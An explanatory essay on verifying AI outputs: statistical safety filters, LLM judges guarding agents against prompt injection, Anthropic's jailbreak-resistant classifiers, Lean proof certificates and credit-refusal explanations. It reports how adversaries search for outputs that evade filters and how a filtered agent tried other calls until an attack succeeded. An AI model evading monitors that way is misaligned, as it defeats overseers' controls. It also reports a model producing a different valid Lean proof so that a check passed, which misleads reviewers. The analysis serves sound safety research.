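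All of this assumes that a future forbidden output is *exchangeable* with the calibration examples, so that its score is equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs. An adversary breaks this assumption by searching for outputs with low scores, and the calibration examples don't limit how many the search will find. When Ray altered the text given to 11 judges without changing what was being judged, the miss rates of eight rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

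Ray proves that an operator can restore the guarantee by calibrating to a stricter target, if she knows the largest increase in misses that an adversary could cause at any threshold. But tests can only show that this increase is at least a certain size. Without a proved upper limit, the 5 per cent figure applies to ordinary users and not to attackers. An inequality from Amer and colleagues similarly implies that if one use in 10,000 comes from an adversary who succeeds half the time, at least 50 forbidden outputs get through per million uses, however low the filter's average error is.

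### Twenty-three judges on one test

Ray had 23 language models judge the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, the test of agents described in the previous section. The 97 permitted instructions were ordinary user requests, and the 35 forbidden ones were attackers' goals. Each judge scored every instruction from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to break a safety or security policy.

One measure of a judge is how often it gives a forbidden instruction a higher score than a permitted one, counting ties as half. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The judges achieved between 66.0 and 85.8 per cent, and bigger models were not consistently better. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, achieved 81.3 per cent, and no other judge beat it by more than chance could explain. The judges may still differ in quality, because with so few forbidden instructions the test could typically detect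 only differences of about 10 percentage points or more.

The shortage of forbidden examples mattered even more for calibration. Ray repeatedly set thresholds on half of the instructions and tested them on the other half, which left about 17 forbidden examples for calibration. When the target was to miss at most 5 per cent of forbidden instructions, all 23 judges had to block everything. With a 10 per cent target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0 per cent of the forbidden instructions but blocked 78.0 per cent of the permitted ones. With a 20 per cent target, it missed 13.8 per cent, but this estimate was so uncertain that the true rate could have been above the target.

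The judges had a difficult task because they saw only the instructions, not their source. Ray tested the effect of the source separately with 123 pairs in which the tool call was the same and only the stated source of the instruction differed. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 pairs. One with 3 billion weights made little use of the source, scoring the unauthorised version higher in 15 pairs and both versions equally in the other 108.

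Training a model as a filter doesn't guarantee good results either. Llama Guard 3, a filter for harmful content, missed 46 per cent of the attackers' instructions and blocked 10 per cent of the permitted ones. On another set of 60 tool calls, it missed 15 per cent of the violations and blocked 9 per cent of the permitted calls. Its error rates on one kind of violation don't reliably predict its error rates on another.

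These tests score each instruction once, whereas an agent reacts to being blocked. Ray therefore used two of the judges to filter a working agent's calls, with 949 runs for each judge. Without a filter, 45 attacks succeeded. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, only four succeeded, but it blocked 78 per cent of all calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, which blocked 12 per cent of calls, 30 attacks succeeded, a reduction that could be due to chance.

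In a further comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge's filter, and five succeeded only with it. In those five runs, the agent tried something else after the filter blocked it, and this led to a successful attack. An operator can't predict this effect from error rates measured on a fixed list of instructions.

### A filter in service at Anthropic

Anthropic has published detailed figures for a filter that guards its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Its developers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted categories, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote requests and replies for each category as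 training data for two classifiers. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the reply token by token so that the wrapper could stop it partway through. Anyone with the constitution can read the rules, but the classifiers' weights determine what the system blocks.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would extract answers to all ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a method that got even half the detail of an unguarded model on all ten, though the prototype also refused far too many ordinary requests. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but the learned classifier had flagged the reply, and an error in the ordinary code around it then let up to 128 more tokens through to the participant.

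An improved version, which covered chemical weapons, blocked more than 95 per cent of new automated attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the model without a filter. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs much less computation. A *linear probe* screens every exchange by multiplying the guarded model's internal values by weights and adding up the products. The model has already computed those values, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high, the wrapper sends the exchange to a second classifier and combines the two scores. In December 2025, about 5.5 per cent of traffic to Claude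 Sonnet 4.5 went to the second classifier.

The researchers compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
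| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design saves a large and well-established amount of computation, but it reduces refusals by less than the paper's first figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. In their own comparison, however, the older design refused only 0.073 per cent, and two of the other designs refused less than the final one.

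The evidence that the final design is harder to defeat is even weaker. Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the rate they found them in the first design, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The single discovery took 30 hours, and the whole effort took about 1,736 hours. Attackers in a limited contest can also miss methods that others would find. Experts working outside the reward programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found methods that worked across all the questions against the third design.

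The 0.05 per cent covers all refusals, including correct ones, although *Exstill* presents it as the share of harmless queries refused. The filter therefore wrongly blocked at most 500 queries per million, which is far better than the 2 per cent in the worked example. The figure does not measure misses on real traffic, because nobody has counted the forbidden replies that the filter passed.

### Whether several filters multiply the protection

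Sharma and colleagues justify using more than one filter with the "swiss-cheese" model of accidents, in which each layer of protection has holes that the next layer may cover. If three filters each miss 5 per cent of forbidden outputs, and any of them can block, multiplying the rates gives a joint miss rate of one in 8,000. This calculation is valid only if the filters' errors are independent, as with the taxiing aircraft's three distance monitors. In the example with 1,000 forbidden outputs per million, the results would range as follows.

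| How the filters' errors relate | Forbidden outputs that pass | Permitted outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.125 on average | about 58,700 |
| All three make the same mistakes | 50 | 19,980 |
| Same misses, but different false blocks | 50 | 59,940 |

In the last row, adding two filters increases false blocks without reducing misses. According to Ray, however the filters' errors are related, the combined miss rate can't exceed the lowest individual miss rate, and the combined false-block rate lies between the highest individual rate and the sum of all the rates. Individual error rates are not enough to work out how much protection the filters provide together, so somebody has to test them together on the same outputs.

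Learned filters can fail together for many reasons. They may start from similar language models or learn from the same examples, and a category missing from the constitution would be missing from the training data of every filter built on it. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their filters ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The rankings of two separate classifiers were more alike than those of the probe and the larger classifier, perhaps because the probe uses the guarded model's internal values instead of the text alone. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone or averaging the scores of the two classifiers.

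This is good evidence that different designs are worth combining, but not that their errors are independent. The gain from averaging can also be small. In Ray's test, the average of three judges ranked a forbidden instruction above a permitted one 83.9 per cent of the time, compared with 81.4 per cent for the best single judge.

In Anthropic's final design, the second classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so it can't catch what the probe misses. If two filters each miss 5 per cent of harmful outputs and both must flag an output before the wrapper blocks it, the pair misses between 5 and 10 per cent. This arrangement costs less and produces fewer false blocks. The operator can limit the extra misses by setting the first filter's threshold low, which sends more exchanges to the second.

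Filters that err independently on ordinary traffic may not do so under attack. The one-in-8,000 figure applies to a forbidden output drawn at random, but an adversary will keep looking for one that passes all three filters.

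## Machine-checked mathematics: verifying the answer instead of the model

A learned filter only estimates whether a text breaks a rule. Some questions allow an exact check instead, which rewording cannot defeat.

Suppose a program asks a model for two factors of 8,051, and the model answers 83 and 97. The wrapper can settle the matter with one multiplication:

```
def accept(n, p, q):
    return p > 1 and q > 1 and p * q == n
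```

83 × 97 is 8,051, so the answer is right whether it came from a large network, a lucky guess or an attacker. The check must also require both factors to exceed 1, because otherwise the model could answer 1 and 8,051.

If the model reports that it found no factors, the code cannot determine from that report whether the number is prime. The same report would be correct for 8,053, which is prime, and wrong for 8,051. The wrapper would need other evidence to accept a claim that a number is prime.

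A *certificate* is evidence a simple program can check. It covers one answer and proves nothing about the weights, whereas the proofs about the ACAS Xu networks had to cover every input in a region.

### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematical proof can serve as a certificate if someone writes it in a language with exact rules. Computers have produced formal proofs for a long time. *Logic Theorist*, which *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) calls the first AI program in history, dates from 1956 and could prove 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. Lean is a modern *proof assistant*, a programming language in which people or models write statements and proofs for a computer to check. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

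```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (f : A → B) (g : B → C) (a : A) : C :=
  g (f a)
```

The first line is the statement. It takes any three propositions A, B and C, and assumes that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A is true. The conclusion, after the last colon, is C. The second line is the proof. Lean treats a proof that A implies B as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the *kernel* works through the second line from the inside:

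1. a is a proof of A.
2. f takes a proof of A, so f a is a proof of B.
3. g takes a proof of B, so g (f a) is a proof of C, which is what the statement requires.

If a model had written `g a` instead, the kernel would have rejected it, because `g` takes a proof of `B` and `a` is a proof of `A`.

Serious proofs contain too many steps to write out this way, so people use *tactics*, which are programs that search for the steps. A tactic or a language model can make errors without endangering the result, because the kernel checks the finished proof. One project listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, accepts contributions from AI agents and runs the kernel on every submission. According to its description, even an adversarial agent cannot poison the library. The kernel does keep out invalid proofs, but an agent could still contribute a valid proof of a theorem that doesn't mean what its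 name suggests.

### What the kernel's verdict depends on

The trusted base consists mainly of the kernel, the axioms the proof may use, and the match between the formal statement and the intended one.

Kernels are small, but they can still contain bugs. Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in the kernel of Coq, another widely used proof assistant. The usual defence is a second checker written by a different programmer, since a false proof would then have to exploit an error in both. Carneiro wrote one for Lean, described in *Lean4Lean* (2024), that can check all of Lean's main mathematical library.

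Axioms are an easier way to cheat. Lean lets a user declare any statement as an axiom, and a user can prove anything from a false one such as 0 = 1. Lean also accepts "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof. A program can catch both, because Lean will list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the one behind "sorry". Most mathematics needs only three standard axioms. Some proofs also rely on the result of a compiled program, so trusting them requires trusting Lean's compiler too, and the list shows this dependence.

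No program can fully check the match between the two statements, because one of them is in somebody's head or in ordinary prose. Suppose the lender wants to prove that every loan between £1,000 and £5,000 is smaller than the borrower's income, and a programmer swaps the two limits:

```
theorem affordable (loan income : Nat)
    (h₁ : loan > 5000) (h₂ : loan < 1000) :
    loan < income := by omega
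```

The last word calls a tactic for arithmetic, and Lean accepts the theorem. The intended claim is false, since a loan of £2,000 to someone with an income of £1,000 refutes it. But no number is both above 5,000 and below 1,000, so the theorem covers no loans, and Lean would also accept the opposite conclusion. An author can guard against this mistake by also proving that at least one loan satisfies the hypotheses. Other mistakes are harder to notice. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean's natural numbers gives 0, so a familiar-looking formula can mean something the reader doesn't expect.

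Such mismatches were common even in a standard test. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (*miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, 2025) examined 488 competition problems that researchers use to compare theorem provers. In more than half, the formal statement differed from the informal one, though some of the differences were only simplifications. They also had AI systems translate each problem and then prove it, and gave credit only if the result matched the original problem. The best combination of systems succeeded on about 36 per cent of problems, compared with the roughly 67 per cent expected from multiplying the published accuracies of 97 per cent for translation and 69 per cent for proving.

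### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, an early success of this approach, learned to write Lean proofs by trial and error, and only the attempts that the kernel accepted counted. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). A language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements for training. Many of the translations could be wrong without doing much harm, because AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated problem.

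For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, however, the statements had to be right, so people translated the six problems by hand. AlphaProof proved three, including the hardest, which only five of 609 contestants had solved. One proof took minutes and others up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A companion system solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof failed on the two combinatorics problems, and its failure gave no information about them.

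Within a year, language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary prose, which human graders had to read. Such proofs become harder to check as the problems get harder. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After experts commented, the company considered at least five of the proofs likely to be correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, and one that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

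By August, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with Lean proofs and taken responsibility for their correctness. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) explains that a sceptical reader had to confirm that the proofs used only the three standard axioms, run them through a separate checking tool, and read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. But the status of those statements was "agent-reviewed". If that means that AI agents compared them with the intended claims, the trusted base still included a learned component.

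### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and that a typical result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

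The repository lists a Lean proof for about 42 per cent of its main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a proof and 216 do not. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a rougher figure from a company representative, who said that about half of the results had come out without full verification. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers, warns that some unformalised results could contain errors, and promises to correct them in new versions while keeping the old ones public.

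The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Fakti reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits experts. A kernel catches this kind of mistake, provided that someone formalises the argument.

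The number of failed attempts matters only for the uncertified results. The product of 83 and 97 is 8,051 however many wrong factors the model tried first. Without certificates, the model's false claims of success are mixed in with the true ones. If it failed on 3,600 problems and wrote a convincing but invalid proof for 2 per cent of them, it would add 72 false results to a few hundred true ones. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help others estimate this risk.

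Independent mathematicians have so far examined only part of the collection. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious, in those without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant and found that only one had been formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

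Poor writing slows much of the reviewing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked ChatGPT about the collection and got a reply that called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". That reply is also the output of a learned model, so it does not establish whether the proof is valid.

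### A verified theorem and an unverified paper

Even a manuscript with a Lean proof can contain a wrong argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factorises the expression as

```
(x − 1)(x + 1)²
```

and asserts that neither factor is negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn the argument into Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and the kernel accepted its proof, but the proof that the user had submitted was still wrong.

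This happens because the model keeps revising its Lean code until it compiles without "sorry" or extra axioms, and this test does not compare the code with the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the model can pass only by writing a different proof.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about whether fluid flows described by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Bastounis and colleagues found larger differences here between the paper and the Lean proof. At one step, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function by m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. At another step, which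 estimates the effect of pressure, both the bound and the method of proof differ.

Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code gives no assurance about the paper, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes the code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean version is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds. Mathematicians also want to understand why it holds and to reuse the intermediate results, so they need a paper whose lemmas are correct.

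The researchers also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the theorem about perfect filters, this result covers every possible text and doesn't predict how often a particular translation will fail. Two careful people can compare one lemma with its Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues did this and describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

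A dispute about a later result concerns the statement that was proved. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. The 1,147-page proof stayed private while a committee of five physicists examined it, and the committee then released the Lean code. Peter Woit, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes unless it comes with further properties. Woit is a fierce critic of the announcement, but anyone can check this objection against the wording of the problem. If he is right, the kernel correctly accepted the proof, but OpenAI's description of the result is still misleading. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he notes that the committee's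 own assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material mainly compare the Lean statements with the claims in prose. This comparison is useful, but it can't establish that the prose claims answer the prize question.

### Programs that come with proofs

The same method works for program code. A model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a formal specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the pair. LeanGuard, the gate for agents, has a proof of this kind. A proof about a sorting program covers every list, including those that no one tested.

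The specification again needs care. If it requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain every item exactly as often as the input does. Even then, it doesn't limit how long the program runs.

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often off-the-shelf language models can produce verified programs from formal specifications. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages, and the models succeeded on 82 per cent of those in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. These rates are only roughly comparable because the problems differed between languages. Dafny also automates more of the proof by passing the logical conditions to a solver, which makes proofs easier to write but enlarges the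 trusted base, since an error in the solver could let a faulty program through. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. On an easier task, where the Dafny program already exists and only the proof is missing, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

A failed attempt wastes time but does not compromise safety. If the checker rejects 73 per cent of the Lean attempts, the user has no program for those tasks, but also no faulty program that looks verified.

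### Answers without certificates

This approach requires answers that are much easier to check than to find. Someone who tries the primes in order needs 23 divisions to find that 83 divides 8,051, but only one multiplication, 83 × 97, to check it. For suitably chosen numbers with many hundreds of digits, no known method finds the factors on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, yet multiplying the factors to check them takes a fraction of a second.

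Many decisions that people want a model to make do not have this structure. A doctor who receives the diagnosis "pneumonia" can confirm it only by examining the patient, which is the work the model was meant to do. No formal statement defines which chest X-rays show pneumonia. A program can check whether a job applicant holds a required licence, but not whether she would do the job better than the people the employer turned down. Like the lender's refused applicants, those people leave no outcome to compare.

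A weather forecast is easy to check, but the check comes too late for the wrapper to use. If a model forecasts no frost and a farmer leaves the crop uncovered, the thermometer will show whether the forecast was right the next morning, when the crop may already be dead. A single morning's reading also can't refute a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of frost.

Parts of such decisions can still have certificates. For example, code can check that a prescribed dose is below the legal maximum or that a work schedule never assigns one nurse to two wards at once. These checks are useful, but a dose below the maximum can still be of the wrong drug.

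### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending certificates to AI systems that act in the physical world, using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or that the probability of a violation stays below some bound.

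For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, and the specification would set upper and lower limits on blood sugar. A learned controller could choose a dose by any method, but the pump would deliver it only with a proof that blood sugar stays within the limits. As with Lean, the advantage is that nobody has to understand the controller's weights.

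Critics reply that the proof covers only a model of the patient. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that mathematics starts from rules that people have fixed, whereas nobody has a complete set of rules for bodies, societies or the weather, or measurements good enough to apply such rules. A patient who has just exercised may respond to insulin more strongly than the model allows, and a dose correctly proved safe for the model would then be dangerous. The proof about the taxiing aircraft had the same weakness on a small scale, because it relied on an assumed limit on measurement error.

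A world model can allow for a range of responses instead of predicting one exactly, and the proof holds for the real patient if the range includes everything that really happens. The pump could also compare each reading with the model's predictions and switch to a fixed, cautious dose when they disagree. But a wider range makes proofs harder to find, and if the range is wide enough, no dose can be proved safe, not even zero. Engineers therefore have to know the patient's possible responses fairly precisely, and they learn these from experiments, whose results are statistically uncertain.

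The proposal is most convincing when the world model closely matches what it describes, as with a program and the computer that runs it, and least convincing for systems that mainly affect people. A world model for a chatbot would have to predict what readers do with its advice, and the specification would have to define harm, which developers of learned filters have not managed to do either.

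## A refused loan: dividing one prediction among its inputs

Nobody can check whether a refused applicant would have repaid her loan, but lenders in the United States and the EU have to give her reasons for the refusal.

When a written rule causes a refusal, the code shows the reason. The loan program from the first section refuses a 17-year-old before it calls the model, so her age is the only reason. The code also shows that at 18 she would get a score, though not necessarily a loan. If the program refuses an applicant because of the score, however, the code shows only that a number fell below a threshold, and somebody has to work out which parts of the application lowered it.

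### Reasons under US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and the federal rule Regulation B sets out what lenders must do to comply. A lender that refuses a complete application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the regulation, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender cannot just say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score."

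*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) official commentary on these duties, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If an automatic rule causes the refusal, such as a rule against lending to minors, the notice must name the factor that triggered the rule. If a score causes it, the notice must name the factors that mattered most, even when their connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

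The commentary also describes how a lender can choose the reasons when it uses a *scorecard*, the traditional kind of credit model, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 78 and she gets 60.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
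|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 34 |
| Debt | 25 | 31 | 41 |
| Job tenure | 15 | 16 | 18 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, her weakest factor is income, at 12 points below average, followed by debt, at 6 below. Compared with all applicants, her weakest factor is debt, at 16 points below average, followed by income, at 14 below. The law allows either comparison. On a scorecard with twenty factors, the choice of comparison could determine which factors appear on the notice.

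A neural network does not give income its own set of points, because the effect of income on the score can depend on debt. The CFPB issued two circulars about such models, in 2022 and 2023. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the first said that creditors may not use complex algorithms if they then cannot give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. The second said that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when none of its reasons is the real one (CFPB, 2023).

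Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day in the bureau's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau withdrew them because it had adopted a policy of avoiding guidance, and it did not dispute what they said. The withdrawal changes little for a refused applicant, since the regulation and its commentary still require accurate reasons. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 with much the same content as the first circular. The number may be a mistake for the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, but lenders must give accurate reasons either way.

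A more important change took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule removed every reference in Regulation B to disparate impact, which is discrimination through a practice that looks neutral, such as a score that disadvantages women because of career breaks. It is unclear whether the courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. If they do, an applicant will still learn which factors lowered her score but will find it harder to challenge their use.

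### Reasons under EU law

An Austrian woman, identified as CK in the court papers, tried to get a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

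CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) established that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must still give an explanation when the calculation is complex. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the result. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used her data as well as which data it used. This is more than Regulation B requires.

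The Austrian court's expert wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a year of other people's scores for comparison, so she could check the explanation. The CJEU did not give her a direct right to all this. If a company claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure altogether.

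These rights apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. Companies can't avoid them by buying the score from someone else. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the score itself counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output, such as a credit score. Someone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements if she considers the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for credit scoring to December 2027. Article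 86 is in a different chapter from those rules but covers only high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether an applicant can rely on it before then.

### Sharing out the score

All these duties depend on someone being able to find out what lowered a score. Suppose a lender approves applications that score 0.50 or above, and an applicant has a low income and high debt. The lender runs the model on her application and on three altered versions of it.

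| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.70 | Approve |
| Low | Ordinary | 0.50 | Approve |
| Ordinary | High | 0.60 | Approve |
| Low | High | 0.20 | Refuse |

The first row is the *baseline*, and her score is 0.50 below it. Low income alone accounts for 0.20 of the difference and high debt alone for 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, so it isn't obvious which of them to attribute it to.

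In 1953, Lloyd Shapley solved the general problem of how to divide money that players earn together. His method adds the players one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each player the average amount they add to the total.

| Order of changes | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Debt, then income | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Average | −0.30 | −0.20 |

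Income therefore receives −0.30 and debt −0.20. For n features, the *Shapley value* of feature i is

```
φᵢ = Σ  |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

Here v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

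The method has four properties, and Shapley proved that no other method has them all. The shares add up to the whole difference from the baseline. Features that always have the same effect get the same share, and a feature that never has an effect gets nothing. If a model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs. Exact calculation needs a score for every set of features, or about a billion scores for 30 features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced approximations called SHAP, which lenders and many others now use.

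A notice that listed "income" and "debt", in that order, would be a reasonable answer to the question in Regulation B but a poor guide for the applicant. She would be approved if either her income or her debt alone were ordinary, with a score of 0.60 in the first case and exactly 0.50 in the second. From the notice, she might conclude that she has to fix both, or that reducing her debt would not be enough.

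The shares also stay the same wherever the lender sets the cut-off, because the formula divides the score rather than the decision the applicant cares about. With a cut-off of 0.55, reducing her debt would no longer be enough to get the loan, but income would still receive −0.30 and debt −0.20.

One improvement is to divide the decision itself among the inputs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) propose such Shapley values in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, mainly because the usual ones can give credit to features that have no bearing on the outcome. In the example, v(S) becomes 1 if the refusal stands and 0 if it does not. At a cut-off of 0.50, only low income and high debt together lead to refusal, so each receives one half. At 0.55, low income is enough by itself, so it receives 1 and debt receives 0. These values change with the cut-off, but the applicant would still need them explained,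 since "one half each" doesn't obviously mean that correcting either input is enough to reverse the refusal.

### A local approximation and a nearby alternative

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, explains a model's score for a single application using the coefficients of a linear formula that approximates the model near that application. To fit the formula, LIME creates many altered copies of the application, gets the model's score for each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.

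The result depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. If the four rows of the example count equally, the best linear formula gives income −0.30 and debt −0.20, the same as the Shapley values. If the applicant's own row has weight 1, each row with one change has weight 1/4, and the row with two changes has weight 1/16, the coefficients become −0.36 for income and −0.26 for debt. Nothing about the applicant or the model determines which weights are right.

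A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with ordinary debt, you would have been approved". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A program searches for the application closest to the real one that the model would approve:

```
minimise  distance(x, x′)   subject to   score(x′) ≥ 0.50
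```

This is close to what the CJEU suggested. Unlike with the other methods, anyone with access to the model can confirm the claim by running the altered application once.

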